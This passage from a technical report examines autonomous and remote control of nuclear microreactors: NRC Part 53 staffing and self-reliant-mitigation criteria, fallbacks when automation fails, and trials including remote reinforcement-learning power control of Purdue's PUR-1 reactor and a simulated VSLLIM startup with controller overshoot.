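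People may be needed nearby to respond quickly to a fire or an intruder, so the finding does not necessarily mean that the reactor itself needs them. A nearby crew might also cost less than a dedicated shift if a mine's electricians or a town's firefighters could do the work alongside their ordinary jobs. They would know the site well but the reactor only slightly, so the developer would have to keep their tasks simple.

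### What the industry expected in 2025

Preliminary answers to Idaho's 2025 survey suggest that few people in the field are ready to rely on the automation instead. In the results Agarwal presented in September, before the survey closed, 13% of respondents were comfortable with AI as part of a nuclear plant's autonomous control system, 64% were not, and 23% were unsure.

The slides do not give the number of respondents. The percentages on this question are consistent with 47 people (6 comfortable, 30 not and 11 unsure), which is also the number of responses in the survey that Agarwal described in 2026. But the share of respondents who thought AI was necessary for autonomous control was 34% in the 2025 account and 21% in the 2026 account, so the two sets of answers may not be the same.

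If the same 47 people answered both 2025 questions, about 16 thought AI was necessary and only 6 were comfortable with it. At least ten therefore thought AI was necessary but were not comfortable with it.

Respondents nevertheless ranked the technical limits of software as the smallest of six challenges. On a scale where 1 is the biggest challenge, software limits averaged 4.53 and the regulatory path 2.32. This ranking may not reflect confidence in learned controllers, since respondents may have been thinking of conventional software, which can also run a reactor autonomously.

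Their plans for emergencies were unsettled. About 45% expected their approach to abnormal conditions to change as they deployed more reactors, and another 21% were unsure. A developer might start with a crew on site and remove it once the first few units have run well. But a few years of quiet operation provide little evidence about rare emergencies, which the crew was there to handle.

### What Part 53 requires

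The NRC's older rules set the minimum number of licensed operators per shift, and a developer who wants fewer has to seek an exemption or a special arrangement. Under Part 53, an alternative for new plants published in March 2026, applicants propose the number, positions and qualifications of their operators, and reviewers use companion NRC guidance to judge the proposal.

The Sandia report helped shape this change. The NRC staff paper *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Human-System Considerations for Advanced Reactors* (2021), written to inform Part 53, quotes the report on passive safety and notes that microreactors may need few or no operator actions to stay safe. In *Development of HFE Review Guidance for Advanced Reactors*, O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2021) studied eight small reactor designs and found that the NRC's existing review methods only partly covered autonomous operation,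 staffing and remote operation.

Part 53 has two classes of plant, with cumbersome names. A "self-reliant-mitigation facility" can deal with accidents without help from people, and every other plant is an "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility". To qualify as self-reliant, a plant has to meet five criteria in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*. In simplified form, the applicant has to show that:

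1. the plant meets its safety limits without crediting human action, which means without counting on it in the safety analysis;
2. the risk assessment reaches the same result for the full set of accidents it considers;
3. no function required for safety has been assigned to a person whose action the analysis credits;
4. the plant's response relies only on features that credible human errors cannot disable, and that do not need manual operation when equipment fails;
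5. the plant has enough layers of protection without any important human action.

None of the criteria sets a time limit. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, had asked for one, suggesting in different comments that seven days or 72 hours without operator action should be enough. The NRC (2026) refused because an arbitrary period would not show that the plant had reached a defined end state. The test does not cover human action after the plant reaches that state.

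This is the main difference from Sandia's classes. In the example above, moving the crew closer would solve the timing problem, but the reactor would still depend on the crew to keep its cooling working. It would therefore be interaction-dependent unless the applicant could show that it had already reached an acceptable end state. A commercial reactor designed like MARVEL could face the same question. If its drums stuck, temperature feedback would hold it in a hot, stable condition until someone turned the drums by command, and the applicant would have to persuade the NRC that this condition was an acceptable end state.

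The NRC also refused a request to list "digital software/controls" among the ways of meeting the fourth criterion. It said the criterion is meant to ensure very robust protection against human error, through inherent features or specially engineered safeguards. In another reply, however, it left applicants free to meet the criteria through automation. The replies leave room for an automatic protection system, but a developer who wants to rely on a learned controller for the same purpose will find little encouragement in them.

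### Running a plant with no operator on site

The NRC says that a self-reliant plant may or may not have people there continuously, depending on its staffing plan. Its operators need a licence, but a simpler one than usual, with no individual application and no NRC medical requirements. The NRC estimated that this would save a plant about $2 million.

These operators can work elsewhere. One person can hold licences for several plants of a comparable design, even at different sites, if the same company holds the plants' licences. But another section of the rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, sets conditions that an applicant with an empty site would have to meet:

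- Enough licensed operators monitor every fuelled reactor continually, and someone is responsible for it at all times.
- They receive the plant's data, including what they need to assess an emergency.
- They can start a shutdown immediately from wherever they are.
- They can promptly send operations and maintenance staff to the site.
- They can consult someone with engineering expertise about situations that their procedures and training do not cover.

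The plan also has to explain who will provide security, firefighting and emergency response. The rule does not specify how many reactors one operator may watch, so an applicant who wants one person to watch 100 would have to justify that number.

Stevens and colleagues asked whether remote operators need a shutdown command at all. Part 53 settles this by requiring one for both classes of plant. The NRC extended the requirement to interaction-dependent plants after a commenter pointed out that their operators might also be off site.

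It may be hard to give a remote operator control of safety systems, because Oncken and colleagues considered this probably impractical under US security rules, and the security levels proposed by Maccarone and colleagues would also prevent it. A developer could instead let the remote operator order an ordinary shutdown from a list of approved commands, since Part 53 does not specify which equipment has to carry it out. But that order would pass through the control system, which might be the part that has failed. A separate, very simple shutdown signal would be safer, provided it satisfied the security rules.

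The clause also makes no exception for a lost link. With Idaho's certifier, the operator would lose the required ability to order a shutdown during an outage unless the design included a separate path for that order.

### Who can refuse a demand for more power

Part 53 allows a reactor to change its output automatically in response to outside signals, such as a town's demand for electricity. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements* set one condition: something has to be able to refuse a demand immediately if it could threaten safe operation. The refusal can come from any one of three sources:

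- an automatic protection system, set to act earlier than the safety analysis requires;
- an automated control system;
- a licensed operator.

The second option is weak because, in the drum example, the plant could meet the letter of this condition with the same controller that wrongly judges the extra power to be safe. Part 53 defines automation broadly, as any device or system that performs a function or task, and the condition does not distinguish learned from conventional control. The plant's other safety requirements would still apply, but a cautious developer would choose the first option, with extra temperature sensors that do not feed the network.

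The rule reserves for people the decision to depart from a plant's licence conditions in an emergency. A plant may do this if the public needs immediate protection and no permitted action would clearly provide it. A senior operator or a holder of the simpler licence must approve the departure first. At an unstaffed site, that person may be hundreds of miles away and may never have handled a real emergency.

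The NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026), which helps reviewers focus on the human actions that matter most for safety, anticipates fully autonomous reactors that need little or no human monitoring, and staffing plans that may include no licensed operators. Part 53 requires licensed operators at every class of plant, so a developer would presumably need an exemption or a further rule change to operate without them. The broader overhaul that the NRC proposed in September 2026 could also change these requirements.

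### Comparing the fallbacks

The studies in the earlier sections make different assumptions about what happens when the automation fails, and several were not designed to examine the question. The table gives the fallback that each one relies on:

| Fallback | Study | What has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic shutdown, with operators on site | Cetiner and Ramuhalli's demonstration reactor; Patterson's evaluation of MARVEL | A separate protection system; for MARVEL, people to finish the shutdown if the drums do not respond |
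| Automatic local controls, with a remote operator | Culler and colleagues | The local controls, which the study assumes are reliable |
| A remote shutdown order and a travelling operator | Naranjo de Candido and colleagues | The link, and a reactor and customers that can wait |
| A call for shutdown when forecasts fail | NAMAC | A check that comes early enough |
| A switch to a different model | ACORN with a failed heat pipe | Recognition of the type of failure |
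| A person takes over at the machine's request | Mascherona and colleagues (European) | A timely request, and a person who understands the plant |
| Unspecified | Tunkle and colleagues; ACORN with an unfamiliar failure | Unknown |

Automatic shutdown is the most convincing of these for fast events, because it needs neither a link nor a person. Somebody still has to find the cause, repair the damage and restart the reactor afterwards, and customers may have no power until then.

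A remote operator is better suited to problems that develop over minutes or hours, when there is time to look at trends and ask an engineer. *Evaluating Remote Operations for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Control*, a dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, describes the feasibility of remote control rooms for nuclear plants as largely unproven. The operator also needs the data link, so designers who rely on remote help after an earthquake have to show that the link would survive.

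A travelling crew can do work that neither of the others can, such as clearing a duct or replacing a sensor, but it takes time to arrive. Naranjo de Candido and colleagues treat the journey mainly as a cost, which is reasonable if the reactor is already safe and only has to restart. If the crew is also supposed to preserve cooling, the safety case has to cover the journey, including the weather and the condition of the airstrip.

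The three fallbacks can work in sequence. A protection system could shut the reactor down within seconds, a remote operator could confirm the shutdown within minutes, and a crew could arrive a day or two later. But each step starts only after a person or an automatic system detects a problem. In the drum example, the readings look normal, so nobody sends a crew. T_notice could then be longer than T_safe, however close the crew is to the site.

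## What have trials on real reactors and test rigs shown?

Most of the evidence comes from paper analyses and simulations, and few US teams have tried autonomous or remote control on real equipment. In July 2026, computers in Idaho kept the power of a small research reactor in Indiana steady, which Idaho National Laboratory calls a first. The trial worked, but the published accounts don't mention a lost link, a misleading sensor or an emergency handover. Other trials have involved some of those hazards, mostly by accident or in simulation.

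### A reactor in Indiana controlled from Idaho

The reactor, PUR-1, dates from 1962 and is at Purdue University, which replaced its analogue controls with digital ones in 2019. Its output is roughly 10 kilowatts, about that of ten microwave ovens, according to Purdue University's *At the nation's only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026). A microreactor generating 5 megawatts of electricity would produce more than a thousand times as much heat.

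Researchers from Idaho, Purdue and the University of Illinois ran the trial in two stages, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026). They first used a digital control loop, then made the loop more autonomous with a reinforcement-learning model. The system smoothed out small fluctuations in power, and nobody at Purdue moved a control rod by hand. It is unclear from the announcement whether the learned model commanded the rod directly or adjusted the loop. The difference matters because a conventional loop between the model and the rod could limit the effect of a bad output.

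Theos, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin*, describe the equipment at Purdue. Together with Idaho's account, their paper gives this path for data and commands:

1. The reactor's sensors send readings to its digital controller, which passes them to a data store.
2. The readings leave the reactor's network by a one-way path and go to a digital twin at Purdue.
3. An Idaho data platform and a Microsoft cloud site in Virginia connect the twin to computers in Idaho.
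4. The Idaho computers calculate a movement for an auxiliary rod and send the command back.
5. A separate controller at Purdue moves that rod. The command never enters the reactor's own control system.

The auxiliary rod is a sealed plastic container of indium foils on an aluminium extension. A motor moves it in the reactor pool, where it slightly changes the reactivity by displacing some of the water that slows the neutrons. In normal steady running, operators correct drifts in power with one of PUR-1's three ordinary control rods, so the trial automated a routine job using a different rod.

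Neither account gives numerical limits for the auxiliary rod. Theos and colleagues describe a predictive controller for the rod that must keep reactor power, added reactivity and the rate of power change within limits. The software that calculates the commands also enforces these limits, so a software fault could defeat them. The rod's physical travel is a firmer limit, because no command can make the rod add more reactivity than its full travel provides.

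The reactor's safety systems could stop the test at any time and, according to Chris Ritter of Idaho National Laboratory, "always have the final say in this experiment". The announcement does not identify the people who could stop it, but Purdue's licensed operators presumably could. Slides on a related project at PUR-1 list two senior reactor operators and one operator on the team (Chatzidakis, 2026).

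### Delays, lost data and a noisy sensor

PUR-1's control system works on a one-second cycle, so Purdue's designers want the whole control loop to finish within a second. In separate tests at PUR-1, encrypting and sending up to 2,000 reactor signals took about 390 milliseconds. That leaves about 610 milliseconds to calculate a command and send it back. If the return trip took as long, only about 220 milliseconds would remain for the calculation. The announcement gives no figure for the longer link to Idaho.

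The importance of a delay depends on how much reactivity the rod adds. Using the neutron data that Theos and colleagues publish, and ignoring temperature feedback, one can calculate two illustrative cases:

| Reactivity added | Initial jump in power | Further rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | About 1.3% | About 0.13% a second |
| 0.001 | About 15% | About 1.8% a second |

A one-second delay hardly matters in the first case. In the second, the initial jump ends before a remote controller could respond, so the rod's size protects the reactor better than a faster link would.

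When readings stop arriving, a Purdue program can continue from its last estimate using the reactor equations, and the PID controller can use this estimate in place of a measurement. This works for short gaps, but a fault that starts during one stays hidden until the readings return. Theos and colleagues show both PID and predictive control operating through bursts of lost data, apparently on a simulated network and not during the July trial.

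The same program looks for readings that differ too much from its forecast. It calculates:

g = ν²/S

Here ν is the difference between the reading and the forecast, and S is the variance expected from ordinary noise. The program raises an alarm if g exceeds 3.84 plus a chosen margin. Without the margin, ordinary noise would trigger the alarm on 5% of readings, or about 180 times an hour at one reading a second. Theos and colleagues therefore suggest tracking the rate of alarms. The test detects sudden faults better than slow drift, because each reading shifts the next forecast slightly towards it.

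The auxiliary rod's ultrasonic position sensor caused unplanned problems. Reflections from nearby objects occasionally gave false positions, and noise in the readings made control of the rod less accurate. The team averaged successive readings and moved the sensor and its target to reduce interference. These problems are the real-hardware equivalent of the wrong drum-angle readings that Tunkle and colleagues left out of their simulations.

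The digital twin's power predictions differed from the measured power by 9.2% on average as the reactor went twice from zero to 10% power, then to 65% and back to zero. Theos and colleagues attribute this mainly to possible errors in calibrating the control rods' effect and to errors passed from one model to the next. With errors that large, the twin could hardly be used to detect a power sensor that reads 4% low.

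### Preparing ACORN for PUR-1

Idaho is also preparing ACORN, its predictive control system, for PUR-1. The 2025 comparison in which Agarwal found erratic results from a neural-network controller used a model of this reactor. The simpler predictive controller in that comparison uses sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy), which fits a short set of equations to data. The table gives each controller's mean squared tracking error, with the number of control actions in brackets:

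| Action interval | PID | Predictive control with SINDy | Predictive control with a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.00003 (177) | 0.00011 (18) | 0.00061 (565) |
| 5 seconds | 0.00005 (110) | 0.00012 (36) | 2.09 (54) |
| 10 seconds | 0.00048 (45) | 0.00014 (30) | 0.00128 (244) |
| 20 seconds | 0.00098 (24) | 0.00064 (17) | 0.00095 (132) |

PID was the most accurate at the two shorter intervals, and SINDy at the two longer ones. SINDy also took the fewest actions at every setting, which would reduce wear on a real rod drive.

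At 5 seconds, the neural-network version's squared error was about 17,000 times that of SINDy and 40,000 times that of PID, so its typical error was about 130 times SINDy's and 200 times PID's. Agarwal gives no units. The neural network's typical error of 1.4 (the square root of 2.09) would be modest if measured in percentage points of power, but if measured as a fraction of full power, it would mean the controller failed completely.

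The neural-network version took far fewer actions at the 5-second interval than at 1 or 10 seconds, so it may have become stuck. Agarwal says it performed comparably when paired with a simple search method. That description is fair at 20 seconds but not at 5. A developer who tested only the other three intervals would have missed the failure.

Hardware tests of ACORN were at an early stage in March 2026. At that time, Agarwal listed remote movement of the auxiliary rod and two-way communication as complete. The wider hardware demonstration was in progress, and work with people supervising the system had not started. Six of the eight proposed test scenarios involve something going wrong. Besides the sensor faults, false data and unexpected reactivity change mentioned earlier, they include drift or noise in the auxiliary rod's position, a slow or blocked link to the remote operator's display,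 and a blocked link combined with false data.

These scenarios cover most of the hazards that the simulations in earlier sections did not test. The July announcement reports none of them. It also does not mention ACORN, and it describes reinforcement learning instead of predictive control, so it is not evidence that ACORN has passed these tests.

For the related Purdue project, Chatzidakis describes a semi-autonomous system that forecasts the effect of each possible action, scores the forecasts and rejects any action that would break a safety limit. Fixed rules also restrict which actions it can consider. The evaluation covers some sensor faults, including increased noise and a small false bias. Chatzidakis warns that a shortage of data from abnormal conditions can limit how well AI detects them.

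### Students in Indiana, a simulated reactor in New Mexico

The same project connected operators at Purdue to a microreactor simulated on a computer at the University of New Mexico. *Testing and Demonstration of Remote and Autonomous Control Architecture* (El-Genk and Schriener, 2026) describes the reactor design, called VSLLIM, which would produce 1 to 10 megawatts of heat, with liquid sodium circulating naturally through the core.

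The researchers used reinforcement learning to train neural networks to copy a conventional controller as it raised the power from 0.5 to 10 megawatts. The conventional controller uses a formula that limits reactivity so that the power rises smoothly. The learned version omits this formula and keeps only a limit on how fast the rods can move, so it relies on the networks having learned to limit reactivity in the same way.

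On 29 October 2025, two Purdue graduate students in Indiana started up the simulated reactor. They sent high-level commands, such as a new power target, and the controller in New Mexico moved the rods. When they set a target of 2 megawatts, the power rose to 2.58 megawatts before falling to about 2.2. With a target of 4 megawatts, it ended at about 4.5.

In an earlier test, the same network had reached 9.93 megawatts against a target of 10, the level used in its training. El-Genk and Schriener then repeated the tests at the lower targets with four networks trained in the same way. The best hit the 2-megawatt target exactly and reached 4.06 megawatts for the higher one, but the network from the demonstration overshot again. Success at the training level therefore did not show which network would perform well at other power levels.

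This is a mild example of a controller operating in a condition it wasn't trained on. Part of the explanation may be that the networks' inputs were reactor power, sodium temperature and sodium flow, but not the target power. El-Genk and Schriener suggest that training at other power levels could help.

An earlier type of network, trained on prepared examples, failed more clearly. It predicted rod positions accurately in testing, but when it controlled the simulated reactor, one version levelled off at 6.37 megawatts instead of 10. Small errors in rod position moved the reactor into conditions unlike those in the examples, and the network had not learned to correct those errors.

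The students also lost contact for a time because the remote-desktop software they used to operate a console computer had automatically generated passcodes that kept logging them out. They could not check whether the reactor had settled until they reconnected, about 47 minutes after the power had first reached their initial target of 1 megawatt. The New Mexico team solved the problem by setting a fixed passcode, but anyone who stole it might be able to use the console without breaking either layer of encryption on its commands.

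The simulated reactor kept running on the last command, as designed for short interruptions. For a long outage, the design calls for putting the plant in a safe state, but El-Genk and Schriener do not report testing this. They also did not add artificial noise to the sensor readings.

### Rigs that cannot run away

Some researchers use equipment that cannot sustain a chain reaction. One team at MIT used a large graphite pile containing natural uranium. Its multiplication factor is about 0.8, so a separate source must supply neutrons continuously. According to slides in Idaho National Laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Symposium 11.0* (2023), the team moved one control rod at random, and a neural network estimated its position from neutron measurements. The system then moved a second rod to the mirror-image position to keep the neutron distribution symmetrical.

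The network located the first rod to within 1.5 centimetres. The best of three methods for detecting faulty data was 95% accurate, and the other two were 75% and 68.5% accurate. The most accurate results needed 120-second measurements, which are far too long for a controller that must respond to a fast event. The MIT team suggested, as a logical next step, having a neural network control the regulating rod of a research reactor. The July 2026 trial was similar but used an auxiliary rod.

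Idaho's MAGNET rig reproduces the heat of a microreactor with electric heaters and heat pipes. Nuclear Engineering International reports that a digital twin used machine learning to predict the temperature of a heat pipe, detected a trend towards an unfavourable level and adjusted the temperature by itself. This tests a controller on hot metal, which PUR-1 cannot do. But the rig has no chain reaction, so it cannot test what happens when a control error raises a reactor's power and creates more heat.

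Another Idaho rig tests the movement of control drums. *ViBRANT applied as a closed loop flux and thermal surrogate* describes a model core in which LEDs stand in for the nuclear reaction and light sensors stand in for neutron detectors. The rig can drive control drums at realistic speeds and release them for an emergency shutdown. Developers could use it to simulate a stuck drum or a wrong angle reading without nuclear fuel.

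### What steady power at 10 kilowatts can show

The trials differ in which hazards they exercised:

| Trial | Lost communication | Bad sensors | Unfamiliar states | Handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUR-1, July 2026 | Real long-distance link, no reported outage | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Other Purdue work on PUR-1 | Bursts of lost data, apparently simulated | Real position errors; tests with noise and bias | Proposed for ACORN | Supervision tests planned for ACORN |
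| New Mexico simulation | Unplanned log-outs | None | Power targets outside the training task | Routine commands only |
| MAGNET | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| MIT graphite pile | None reported | Detection of faulty data | Random movement of a known rod | None reported |

No account describes a person taking over from a failing controller. The New Mexico demonstration came closest, but when the students saw the power overshoot, they set the next target instead of taking over.

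PUR-1 also produces too little heat to test most of the dangerous cases. In an earlier five-hour experiment there, the water near the top of the pool warmed by only about 0.2 °C an hour. Just after a shutdown from full power, radioactive decay would produce roughly 600 to 700 watts, less than a microwave oven uses. Tests at PUR-1 therefore cannot show how a controller would handle failed heat pipes, hot fuel or a core that depends on strong temperature feedback.

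Purdue University states in its application to change PUR-1's licence that the reactor has no engineered safety features, and that its worst hypothetical accident is the mishandling of a fuel plate. Controller errors there are unlikely to do serious harm. PUR-1 is therefore a sensible place to try a new controller, but a trial there that causes no harm is only weak evidence that the controller is safe.

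The evidence from PUR-1 is further limited because the remote controller could move only one auxiliary rod, not the reactor's ordinary rods. Its task was to hold the power steady, which would rarely take the reactor into conditions unlike those in training. The controller in the drum example can raise the power of the whole core, and must do so whenever the town needs more electricity.

Staff at the site could also deal with problems that the controller could not. An unstaffed site would need some other way to start the equipment, notice a faulty position sensor and move it. A short trial cannot show how often such problems would arise. Even 100 hours without a failure would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average of one failure every 33 hours. Idaho National Laboratory does not say how long its trial lasted.

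The trial showed that a controller in another state can receive live readings from a real reactor and return commands in time to keep the power steady. It also showed that a reinforcement-learning model can be part of that loop outside a simulator. The announcement gives no tracking errors, so it does not show whether the model performed better than the digital control loop.

Separating the two control systems also let researchers test a learned controller on a live reactor without giving it access to the main controls. A commercial microreactor could copy the one-way data path and the independent safety system, but a separate small rod would probably not be enough to follow a town's demand. The microreactor's controller would need to move the main drums, so limits on those drums would have to provide the protection that the small rod provided at PUR-1.
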